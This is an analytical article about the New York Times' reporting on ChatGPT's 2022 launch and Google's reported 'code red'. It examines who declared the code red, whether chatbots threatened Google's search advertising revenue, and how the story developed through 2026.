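# New York Times coverage of the ChatGPT launch and Google's "code red"

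## ChatGPT's release and what the Times published about it

Between December 2022 and April 2023, *The New York Times* published several articles about how ChatGPT, a chatbot from the San Francisco company OpenAI, had alarmed Google. The best known appeared on 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. In it, technology reporters Nico Grant and Cade Metz wrote that Google's management had declared a "code red". Later articles described how Google consulted its founders, rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, and planned changes to its search engine. NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) still used the phrase "code red", preceded by "reportedly", almost four years later.

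Readers learned from this coverage that Google treated ChatGPT as an emergency, that chatbots threatened the search business that earned Google most of its money, and that the big technology companies were now in a race that put speed ahead of caution. All three ideas depend on facts about the technology and who already had it.

### The chatbot, and what Google already had

ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage, picks one, adds it and repeats. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit the text; nobody writes in grammar rules or a list of facts. The training text typically includes books, Wikipedia articles, news stories and online chat logs, according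 to the Times article *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?* (Metz, 2022).

A model with only this training continues text, but it may not answer questions well. OpenAI's launch post (2022) described how the company turned such a model into ChatGPT. It started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers, and it adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. It makes a chatbot more helpful and polite, but OpenAI warned that the process contains no "source of truth" and that ChatGPT therefore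 sometimes writes plausible but wrong answers.

Much of the technology behind ChatGPT came from Google. The T in "GPT" stands for transformer, a network design that eight Google employees developed in 2017, according to NPR. A transformer weighs the words of a passage against one another to determine which matter for the next prediction. It can process many words at once during training, so engineers can train it on far more text than earlier designs could handle. Google employees also had an in-house chatbot, Meena, years before the public had ChatGPT, but the company did not release it.

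Google's more recent system was LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. It became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient, which the Times reporters flatly rejected. Only a limited number of outsiders could try LaMDA, through an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen. In their "code red" article, Grant and Metz judged that LaMDA could rival ChatGPT. They also reported that digital advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before. A large part of that was search advertising, the ads beside search results, which advertisers usually pay for when somebody clicks.

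### The release and the early numbers

OpenAI had not planned to release ChatGPT when it did. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) describes the decision, drawing on interviews with unnamed current and former employees. Staff had spent the year preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, for release in early 2023. In mid-November 2022, executives told them to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought an early release would provide feedback for improving GPT-4. OpenAI declined to comment. If the account is right, OpenAI acted out of fear of a competitor's launch before Google did.

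Few people at OpenAI expected much. Meta had already released a chatbot that flopped and withdrawn another language system, Galactica, after three days. On 29 November, the night before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hosted drinks for the team and predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to *Big Tech Muscles In*, the Times's retrospective on the year that followed (Weise, Metz and colleagues, 2023). Some employees ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog.

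OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". More than a million people signed up within five days, by Brockman's count. Carpenter (2022) noted in the 5 December Fortune article *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that demand was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new sign-ups.

The figure of one million users came from OpenAI itself, but the more commonly quoted figure of 100 million users within two months came from a research note that analysts at the Swiss bank UBS issued on 1 February 2023. It spread through a Reuters report, republished by Inquirer Business as *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January, citing data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. According to that data,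 about 13 million unique visitors used ChatGPT on an average day in January, more than double the December level. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* said the UBS estimate was based only "in part" on its figures, and neither Similarweb nor the press reports explained how the analysts got from daily visitors to monthly users.

Two days after the UBS note, Roose reported in the Times that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, a much lower number than the note's, and roughly five million visits a day, citing two people with knowledge of the figures. The user counts might differ because they define users differently. The gap in visits is harder to explain, because Similarweb reported more than 25 million a day that same week, although Roose's sources may have used older figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short post about Roose's column, found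 the 30 million figure much more reliable, since Similarweb infers traffic from information that some browser extensions collect.

A tweet by Brockman also suggests that the UBS series ran high. UBS put ChatGPT at about 57 million monthly users for December 2022, Gizmodo reported, but Brockman tweeted that month, a few days after the first million was announced, that the total was two million. Both numbers can be right only if use grew almost thirtyfold in the rest of the month. Brockman later deleted the tweet, which left only outside estimates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked him to delete it because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Roose.

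The 100 million figure is best read as a rough estimate of website traffic. Little of the larger story depends on it, since even 30 million users in two months was unusually fast growth. Instagram took nearly a year to reach its first 10 million. The Times still used the larger figure in December 2023, when Weise and colleagues wrote that users had passed 100 million "within a few weeks", a higher number in less time than their colleague had reported in February.

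### The paper's first assessments

The Times reviewed ChatGPT as a product before it reported on Google's reaction. The first piece, on 5 December, was by its technology columnist, Kevin Roose. In *The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT*, Roose (2022) called it "the best artificial intelligence chatbot ever released to the general public". He drew partly on his own prompts but mostly on conversations that other users had posted on Twitter. He liked that it could write jokes (some of them funny), working computer code and college-level essays, and that it took earlier messages into account, whereas most chatbots treated every request separately. The underlying technology already existed, he pointed out, but now anyone could use something this capable for free on a simple web page.

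In one of his own small tests, Roose asked for the opening monologue of a late-night show and got topical jokes about Donald Trump leaving the Paris climate accords, a sign that the training text was out of date. When he asked "who is the best Nazi?" he got a scolding reply, which he counted in OpenAI's favour. But he warned that users were already getting round the safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a thought experiment or a scene from a play, and that ChatGPT gave wrong answers even to easy mathematical problems. That same day, moderators at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because so many were incorrect. Roose ended the article with "We are not ready," but did not commit himself on jobs, writing that ChatGPT might be the start of mass unemployment or a handy tool for students and customer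 service departments.

Roose's column barely discusses Google, mentioning in passing that some people thought ChatGPT could make the company obsolete. Carpenter addressed the idea directly in Fortune the same day and said it felt premature. So people were already suggesting that ChatGPT endangered Google more than two weeks before Grant and Metz's "code red" article, which added evidence from inside the company.

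Metz's own article, dated 10 December, was a news feature about trust, based on months of conversations with people who build chatbots and people who use them. They ran the tests it describes. Jeremy Howard, an artificial intelligence researcher, let his seven-year-old daughter question ChatGPT. She asked about the uses of trigonometry, the origin of black holes and why hens sit on their eggs, among other things, and got a clear answer each time. Howard came to see the chatbot as a kind of personal tutor, but told her not to trust everything it produced.

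Aaron Margolis, a data scientist in Virginia with access to LaMDA, asked both LaMDA and ChatGPT to chat as if they were Mark Twain. LaMDA produced a story in which Twain had worked for Levi Strauss, the maker of blue jeans. The two men did live in San Francisco at the same time, but Twain never worked for Strauss. ChatGPT produced the false claim that the frog in Twain's famous short story could talk. Metz told readers that researchers call such invention "hallucination".

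In the Twain exercise, Google's unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, and OpenAI's public one both made things up. A few anecdotes cannot show how often either system went wrong, and Metz gave no error rates. He rated LaMDA better at free-flowing conversation. This suggests that Google was behind in December 2022 mainly because it had not released anything comparable to the general public, and that fabrication would be a real concern if it did.

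Metz reported that many experts expected the new chatbots to reinvent or even replace search engines. His main warning was about deliberate misuse. The research papers and code behind these systems had circulated freely for years, so no single company could control how people used them, and Howard feared that someone would run millions of bots posing as humans to push a point of view. The print headline, "Chat Bots Can Amaze, But Also Lie", was blunter than the one online.

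### The main articles in order

News reporters wrote most of the Google stories. Grant covered Google, and Metz covered artificial intelligence and had written *Genius Makers*, a book about the researchers who brought the technology to Google and Facebook. Karen Weise, who joined them later, covered Microsoft. Their reports drew on documents, recordings and people inside the companies, many of them unnamed. Roose wrote a column, The Shift, where he could argue and use the first person, although his February 2023 piece contains as much original reporting as many news stories. He also hosted *Hard Fork*, a Times podcast, with the journalist Casey Newton. The podcast contributed an interview with Google's chief executive.

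- 5 December 2022, column: Roose, *The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT*. The paper's first full assessment of the chatbot.
- 10 December 2022, news: Metz, *The New Chatbots Could Change the World. Can You Trust Them?* An explanation of hallucination, with LaMDA and ChatGPT side by side.
- 21 December 2022, news: Grant and Metz, *A New Chat Bot Is a "Code Red" for Google's Search Business*. The "code red" itself, and the case that chatbots could hurt Google's advertising.
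- 20 January 2023, news: Grant (2023), in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, reported that the two founders had held meetings with executives in December and that Google planned more than 20 new products.
- 3 February 2023, column: Roose, *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. The inside story of OpenAI's hurried release.
- 6 February 2023, news: a report on Google's announcement of Bard, available as The Spokesman-Review's *Google answers ChatGPT with its own chatbot*, a reprint without a byline.
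- 21 March 2023, news: Grant and Metz, *Google Releases Bard*. The opening of Bard to the first public users.
- 31 March 2023, podcast: Roose and Newton interviewed Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, on *Hard Fork* and asked him about the "code red".
- 7 April 2023, news: Grant and Weise, *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. Objections from employees whose job was to review the risks.
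- 16 April 2023, news: Grant, *Google Devising Radical Search Changes to Beat Back A.I. Rivals*. Google's plans to rebuild search around the new technology.
- 5 December 2023, news: Weise, Metz, Grant and Mike Isaac, *Big Tech Muscles In*. A retrospective drawn from more than 80 interviews, along with corporate documents and audio recordings.

On 27 December 2023, after these articles had appeared, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, alleging that they had used its journalism without permission to build their products. In September 2026, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. He had not yet ruled when Hendrix (2026) reported on the case that November in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

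## What "code red" meant and who declared it

In the most repeated claim of the coverage, Grant and Metz wrote on 21 December 2022 that ChatGPT's release "led Google's management to declare a 'code red.'" They compared it to pulling the fire alarm, and many hospitals use "code red" to announce a fire. The term has no fixed meaning at a software company, so readers have to infer what it meant at Google from what managers told people to do.

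### The evidence in the December article

Grant and Metz reported that Sundar Pichai had taken part in a series of meetings on Google's AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. They cited a memo and an audio recording they had obtained. These are good evidence because they preserve what people wrote and said at the time, but the reporters do not identify the memo's author or the speakers on the recording in this passage.

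The Times then reports that Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with abuse of the company's products) and other departments to help develop and release new AI prototypes and products until a major company conference expected in May 2023. Employees were also told to build tools that make pictures, as OpenAI's DALL-E does, so the effort went beyond chatbots. The Times gives no separate source for these details, but reporters often attribute a run of related facts only once, and the memo and recording probably cover these too.

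It is harder to give the "code red" sentence that benefit of the doubt, because it appears near the top of the article, far from the memo and the recording, and cites no source. The quotation marks imply that somebody at Google used the words, but a reader cannot tell who, or whether the phrase was an official order or one manager's description of the mood. "Management" could mean the chief executive, his deputies or the heads of a few divisions.

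### From "management" to Pichai

A month later, on 20 January 2023, Grant made the claim more specific. Writing alone this time, he reported that "Mr. Pichai declared a 'code red,'" upending existing plans and speeding up AI development. He gave no source for this sentence either, though the next one, about Google's product plans, cites a slide presentation and two people with knowledge of the plans. The article doesn't show whether Grant had learned in the meantime who gave the order or had just replaced "Google's management" with Pichai's name.

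The sourcing is clearer for the article's main news, the return of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Two people with knowledge of the December meetings, who were not allowed to discuss them, said Page and Brin reviewed the company's AI product strategy, approved plans and pitched ideas for putting more chatbot features into the search engine. Pichai had invited the founders to the meetings.

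Both men had given up their daily roles in 2019. According to the longer text of Grant's article in the Deccan Herald, they had since let Pichai run the company while they pursued projects such as flying-car startups and disaster relief. They visited the offices mostly to check on experimental ventures and until recently had not been very involved with search, so their meetings about it were a departure. A Google spokesperson, Lily Lin, gave Grant a statement about testing AI internally to make it "helpful and safe". In the part he quoted, she neither confirmed nor disputed a code red.

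Other newsrooms also used the phrase but disagreed on who had issued it. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023), published on 31 January, drew on internal documents and unnamed sources. It described Atlas, a project in Google's cloud division, as a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT. The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, published in May, said "Google executives" had issued the code red. The Economist's *Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?* named Pichai but qualified the claim with "reportedly".

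CNBC and the Post had their own sources at Google, which makes it more likely that people there used the phrase. But both wrote after the Times had made the phrase famous, and CNBC did not say whether it came from its documents.

### Pichai's denial

Pichai addressed the question on 31 March 2023 in the Hard Fork podcast episode *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023). Casey Newton repeated the January account that Pichai had declared a code red in December, and asked how life at Google changes after such an announcement. Pichai laughed and said, "I did not issue a code red." He added that other people had "probably sent emails saying there is a code red", since people paraphrase to get things done, and that he was not quibbling with that.

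Pichai confirmed much of the rest. He said he was asking teams to move with urgency and pulling together resources from across the company. He had also called the founders, Page and Brin, who he said had always told him to call whenever he needed them. He had held "a few meetings" with them, and Brin had been spending time with Google's engineers "for a while now". Pichai presented all this as excitement about the technology and did not mention alarm.

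Pichai's denial contradicts Grant's sentence of 20 January but not the one of 21 December. If a vice-president had emailed a division to announce a code red, then "management" had, loosely speaking, declared one, even though Pichai had not.

It is hard to know how far to believe Pichai, who as chief executive had an obvious reason not to sound panicked about a competitor. But he was speaking on a Times podcast, and the paper had already reported that it held a memo and a recording from inside Google, so a flat lie would have been risky. His remark about the emails is more credible because it makes Google sound less calm than he might have wanted, although "probably" suggests that he was guessing and had no particular email in mind.

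Pichai's known remarks to staff from the time are also milder than "code red". At a company-wide meeting that CNBC reported on in mid-December 2022 (reposted by Newsio, 2022), he told employees that Google had "a lot" planned for 2023 and needed to be "bold and responsible". That is only one meeting, and he may have been blunter with his executives.

People at Google probably used the phrase, but there is no good public evidence that Pichai issued a code red. At the end of the podcast, Newton joked that it was still a mystery who had ordered it.

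### How work changed

The evidence that Google redirected its work is much stronger. CNBC quoted an internal memo with instructions for the LaMDA team to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of other projects in the short term. The memo also contained a warning to some employees to stop attending certain unrelated meetings. On *Hard Fork*, Newton said that, as he understood it, the code red meant many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on meeting some goal related to AI. He named no source.

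The Times returned to the decision in its December 2023 retrospective, published online as *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever*. Weise and colleagues opened the article on a Friday shortly before Christmas 2022. A team under Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for an executive meeting on the safety of Google's products, and the slides were finished. At 1 p.m. Walker summoned four of the employees and told them the agenda had changed and they would spend the next few days making new slides.

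The reporters wrote that the whole company's agenda had changed in nine days because Pichai had decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately. Walker had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, the panel of executives due to meet. In this scene, the reporters call Pichai's decision an "edict" and add that edicts were rare at Google.

The dates fit the earlier reporting. If the nine days began with ChatGPT's release on Wednesday 30 November, they ended on Friday 9 December. In January, Grant had reported, based on the slide presentation, that the council met less than two weeks after the release, which would mean the following Monday or Tuesday. Pichai would then have made his decision more than a week before the "code red" article appeared.

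This account supports the substance of Grant's January report, that Pichai ordered the change of course, without relying on the disputed phrase. It is not fully independent, because Grant shared the byline on the retrospective and may have used some of the same sources. The memo that CNBC saw is the best check from outside the Times, but it covers only one team.

It is also unclear how many employees Google reassigned. Grant and Metz wrote of "numerous groups" but gave no head count in that passage. When Google announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, CNBC put them at 6% of employees. That implies a workforce of about 200,000, so numerous groups could still have been a small part of the company. Later retellings have made the change sound total. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google's 'code red' moment as ChatGPT shook the company* says Google declared a "company-wide" code red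 and asked teams to pause existing projects and work entirely on AI, whereas Grant and Metz described the reassignment of teams in some departments until May.

### Has Pichai since accepted the phrase?

In October 2025 Pichai spoke about ChatGPT's release at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Headlines about the talk give the impression that he used the phrase "code red" himself. Telecomlive's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the launch that made the company issue* (2025) reported that he had described how OpenAI's breakthrough forced Google to declare a "code red", but did not quote him using the words. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, on the same talk, credited the phrase to the Times.

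In remarks at Dreamforce quoted by NDTV, Pichai said he was excited when ChatGPT launched, "contrary to what people outside felt", because he knew that "the window had shifted". He said Google's own chatbot still had many problems and that, in a different world, the company would probably have released it a few months later. The Mainstream's article follows the same pattern as Telecomlive's. Its headline describes Pichai recalling the "code red" moment, but its text attributes the code red to "a report at the time" and quotes him on Brin's work with the engineers.

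Pichai played the episode down further in a 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He argued that surprises are normal in consumer internet businesses. YouTube appeared while Google had its own video search, and Instagram appeared while Facebook was popular for photos. He said people do not look back on those moments "with that drama", because Google bought YouTube and Facebook bought Instagram. The comparison is a little convenient, since Google did not buy OpenAI.

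Pichai also returned to the Times podcast in May 2026, for Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026). The hosts recalled his 2023 visit and the perception then that Google was catching up, but neither they nor Pichai mentioned the code red. He does not adopt the phrase or take back his denial in any of these quoted remarks, though interviewers and headline writers have continued to associate the phrase with him.

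The founders' return has held up better, at least for Brin. The few meetings that Grant reported in December 2022 turned out to be the start of a lasting role for him. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites media reports that by December 2025 Brin was back at Google full-time, helping with technical work and urging employees to work longer hours. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters report, says that Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a meeting in April 2026 and pressed Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, to move faster. By then the rival that worried Google was Anthropic, which had just previewed its Claude Mythos model.

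### OpenAI's own code red

On 1 December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own in a memo from Sam Altman to staff. Google had released its Gemini 3 model two weeks earlier to wide praise, and its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million.

The Wall Street Journal and The Information obtained the memo, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race* summarised its main points. To improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, OpenAI would pause work on advertising, shopping agents, health tools and an assistant called Pulse. The people responsible for these improvements would hold a daily call, and Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams. He also told staff that a new reasoning model, due the following week, had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, according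 to Fortune (2025).

This memo leaked too, but senior people at OpenAI then discussed the code red under their own names. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that a code red signals that the company wants to "marshal resources in one particular area" and helps it decide what can wait. Kahn and colleagues reported that this one would last eight weeks, longer than previous ones because of the holidays. Simo said the extra resources had helped with GPT-5.2, released that month, but that the model had been in development for months and the timing of its release was not directly related to the code red.

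Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company's leadership had declared code reds before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Earlier code reds responded to threats from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from Anthropic's Claude. At OpenAI, then, the term had become an established management tool, and it generally meant that employees should drop lower-priority work and concentrate on one goal.

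By that definition, the LaMDA team at Google was under a code red in the winter of 2022–23, whether or not anyone called it that. But the public knows less about Google's code red than about OpenAI's, for which it knows who wrote the order, which projects the order postponed and how long it was meant to last. Google's declaration is attributed only to an unnamed "management", and the chief executive says he did not make it.

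Coverage of OpenAI's memo made the Google story look more settled than it was. The headline of *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) stated that ChatGPT had caused Pichai "to do the same" three years earlier, with no mention of the denial. Two weeks later, in the same magazine, Kahn and colleagues wrote that Google had "declared its own code red", which is closer to what Grant and Metz first reported.

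## The claim that chatbots threatened Google's search business

The "code red" article was partly an argument about money. Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, so a lack of technology could not explain the alarm. Grant and Metz pointed to Google's advertising. Their argument has four premises:

- People will ask chatbots the questions they used to type into Google.
- A direct answer gives people less reason to click on an advertisement.
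- Google will therefore hesitate to turn its search engine into a chatbot.
- Smaller companies, which have less to lose, will move first.

### The people quoted

Amr Awadallah, who had worked at Yahoo and Google, made the advertising point most strongly. If Google gave people the perfect answer to every query, he said, "you won't click on any ads". Grant and Metz wrote only that people would have less reason to click. If Awadallah was right, ad clicks should collapse as the answers improve, whereas the reporters' claim implies only that Google would earn less from each query.

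Margaret O'Mara, a University of Washington professor who studies the history of Silicon Valley, explained why Google might struggle to adapt. She said that for companies that have been enormously successful at one thing, "it is hard to have a second act with something entirely different". Sridhar Ramaswamy, who used to oversee Google's advertising, gave the perspective of smaller firms. A year earlier he had been "despondent" about how hard it was to weaken Google's dominance of search, but now he saw an opportunity.

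Awadallah and Ramaswamy knew Google's business from the inside, which makes their views worth considering, but both ran companies that stood to gain if they were right, as the Times told its readers. Awadallah's startup, Vectara, was building similar technology, and Ramaswamy's company, Neeva, ran a search engine that competed with Google.

Margaret Mitchell, who had helped start Google's Ethical AI team and now worked at the AI company Hugging Face, expected gradual change. She called Google Search "fairly conservative" and said, "It tries not to mess up a system that works." Many experts agreed, according to Grant and Metz. Google's search engine already used language models to answer some questions directly, and the company's advertising business had survived the early direct answers. If someone asked whether aestheticians stand a lot at work, the search engine replied with a short description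 of the job.

### The innovator's dilemma

The argument resembles the theory that Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, proposed in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) to explain why well-run companies so often lose to newcomers. What Christensen called a disruptive technology starts out worse than the established product by the standards of the leading firm's best customers, and it is usually less profitable. Managers who sensibly listen to those customers and invest where returns are highest will neglect it. The technology then improves until the same customers want it, by which time newer firms are ahead. Christensen's best-known example was the disk drive industry, where established manufacturers repeatedly lost to firms selling smaller drives that the existing customers had not wanted.

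NPR applied the theory to Google in November 2026 and described two ways a company can go wrong. It may recognize a new technology's potential but hold back to protect its profits, or it may be too absorbed in its main business to notice that potential. The second does not describe Google well after ChatGPT's release, since Google had built much of the technology itself and reassigned teams within weeks. Marissa Mayer, an early Google executive who still owns shares in the company, told NPR, "This is not a technology that's happening to Google."

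Fear for its advertising profits is a more plausible reason for Google's caution before December 2022, but Google may instead have been protecting its reputation. Grant and Metz noted that chatbots mix fiction with fact and can produce biased or hateful text, which could damage Google's brand. A startup would have less reputation to lose than Google. Either motive would have led Google to keep LaMDA from the general public, so the delay alone cannot confirm Christensen's theory.

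### Samsung, Bing and Neeva

The Times returned to the threat on 16 April 2023 with *Google Devising Radical Search Changes to Beat Back A.I. Rivals*, which opened with the news that Samsung might replace Google as the default search engine on its devices with Microsoft's Bing, which had recently added AI. Google employees learned of the possible switch in March, and internal messages reviewed by the Times described the reaction as "panic". An estimated $3 billion in annual revenue depended on the Samsung contract. A similar contract with Apple, worth an estimated $20 billion, was due for renewal that year.

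The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that Samsung had suspended its internal review of a possible switch and would keep Google as the default search engine in its web browser for the time being. The threat had frightened people at Google, but it concerned which search engine came with a phone and did not show that users were choosing to leave Google for Bing.

The same article reported that Google was racing to build a new search engine based on AI while adding AI features to the existing one. Designers, engineers and executives were working on the new features in "sprint rooms" under the project name Magi. Google's spokeswoman, Lara Levin, replied that not every "brainstorm deck or product idea leads to a launch", but confirmed that AI features were coming to search.

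Google began public tests of AI-written answers in May 2023. A year later it introduced AI Overviews, summaries at the top of the results page, to users across the United States. AI Mode, which answers queries in conversation, followed in 2025. Mitchell's prediction held for about the first two years, because Google mostly added to its existing results page. Google had hesitated, but by late 2026 NPR was describing an overhaul.

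Neeva introduced its own AI answers in early 2023, but in May it announced that it would close its consumer search engine, before it could exploit the opening Ramaswamy had seen. Its founders said that building a search engine had been easier than persuading ordinary users to switch to it. Snowflake, a data company, bought Neeva that month, and Ramaswamy became Snowflake's chief executive in 2024.

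OpenAI moved first, as the argument predicted, and became a much stronger competitor than Neeva. Michael Smith of Carnegie Mellon University said in Marketplace's *Why did Alphabet stock plummet today?* (2026) that Google used to face Bing and sites few people had heard of, but now faces OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which have competitive products. Meta, like Microsoft, is not a small company with little to lose.

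### Did people stop searching?

Many people now take questions to chatbots, but they have not stopped using Google. In October 2026, Pichai said that Google queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and credited the company's investment in AI, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). However, queries can grow faster than the number of things people want to find out, because someone using AI Mode may type several follow-up questions where one ordinary search would have been enough.

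The shift to chatbots also affected the US government's antitrust case against Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in part through contracts, including the Samsung and Apple agreements, that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. In his September 2025 opinion on remedies in *United States v. Google*, he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the 2023 trial had testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, but it was a central subject of the 2025 remedies hearing.

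Mehta found that tens of millions of people used chatbots to gather information they had previously looked for through search engines. But Google still dominated the market, he found, and no existing rival had taken share from it. The government wanted him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both, partly because AI companies were now better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. The threat that the Times had described in 2022 thus helped Google avoid both measures. Mehta did ban exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

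### Search revenue since 2021

The Times put Google's search business at $149 billion, its revenue in 2021. The totals below for 2022 and 2023 are sums of the quarterly figures in opencapital.sh's *Google Search & other*, a compilation of Alphabet's reported results. Those for 2024 and 2025 come from Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026).

| Year | Search revenue | Growth on the year before |
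|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $149.0 billion | – |
| 2022 | $162.5 billion | 9% |
| 2023 | $175.0 billion | 8% |
| 2024 | $198.1 billion | 13% |
| 2025 | $224.5 billion | 13% |

Google's search revenue rose by about half in four years, and it grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than in ChatGPT's first year. Pichai reported growth of 19% for the first quarter of 2026 in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and 17% for the second in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Alphabet reports this revenue as "Google Search & other", which includes advertising in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so the figures slightly overstate the search engine's own revenue. They also don't show how much Google would have earned without chatbots, but any prediction that ChatGPT would shrink the business within three years was wrong.

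Figures on clicks are a more direct test of Awadallah's claim. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports them from Alphabet's quarterly filing. Paid clicks on Google's search engine and its other properties rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, even though Google now answered many queries directly. The average price of a click rose 4%, and together the two increases account for revenue growth of about 12%.

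The milder claim, that a direct answer leaves less reason to click, has held up better. Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by more than 11% in the first half. Query growth sped up over the same period. The trend in clicks per query therefore worsened, assuming that ads in Gmail, Maps and Play did not cause the slowdown in clicks.

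A Pew Research Center study from July 2025 found that people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in about 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company* that Pew measured clicks to websites, not Google's advertising revenue. The questions that bring up a summary may also be ones that would have led to fewer clicks anyway. Google loses almost no advertising revenue when a child asks a chatbot why hens sit on their eggs, but it loses much more when someone uses one to compare insurance policies.

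### What AI Mode does to revenue

In October 2026 Google confirmed part of the argument. Philipp Schindler, its chief business officer, told investors that AI Mode currently earned less from its queries than traditional search, and that this was one reason search revenue was growing more slowly. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) reported that he did not say how much less. Schindler also said that Google would not otherwise have received most AI Mode queries. Many come from people starting to decide what to buy, and he expected them to create more advertising opportunities over time.

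An example with invented numbers shows how revenue can rise while each conversational query earns less. Suppose Google handles 100 queries in one year, all traditional, and earns $1 from each. The next year queries grow 20%, to 120. Of these, 30% get conversational answers, which earn 60% as much. Revenue changes by:

1.20 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 1.056

Revenue therefore rises 5.6%, although the average query earns 12% less than before. Changing any one of the three assumptions far enough turns the rise into a fall:

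- Conversational answers spread to more than about 42% of queries. At 50%, revenue falls 4%.
- Each conversational answer earns less than about 44% as much as a traditional one. At 40%, revenue falls 1.6%.
- Queries grow by less than about 14%, for instance because people take more of their questions to ChatGPT.

The same numbers can be used to check Schindler's point about additional queries. The second year has 36 conversational queries. If all 20 of the extra queries are conversational, the other 16 replaced traditional searches. The extra queries bring in $12 (20 × $0.60) and the replacements lose $6.40 (16 × $0.40), which again leaves Google $5.60 ahead. But if a conversational query earns only 40 cents, the extra queries bring in $8 and the replacements lose $9.60. That leaves Google $1.60 behind, even though most of the conversational queries are additional, as Schindler says AI Mode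 queries are. Outsiders cannot tell how close Google is to such a loss without knowing what AI Mode earns per query.

The example also shows why Google would release a product that earns less. Google still earns 60 cents from a query that moves to AI Mode but nothing from one that moves to ChatGPT. Chirag Shah, a professor at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" but had to, because otherwise somebody else would.

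The gap may also narrow. Some of the shortfall so far may come from answers that had no ads, and Schindler said Google was putting more ads into AI Overviews and AI Mode and extending them worldwide for the first time, according to Lichtenberg. Alphabet told shareholders that it generally works on the user's experience first and earning money second, and warned that its AI features might affect revenue growth and profit margins.

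### The third quarter of 2026 and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet reported on 28 October 2026 that its third-quarter search revenue had grown 12% to $63.35 billion, below the 15% growth analysts expected. That was still fast for a business of that size, but it was down from 17% the quarter before, and investors had been watching for signs that AI was taking business from search. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, said investors needed to see search "accelerating, not decelerating" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*).

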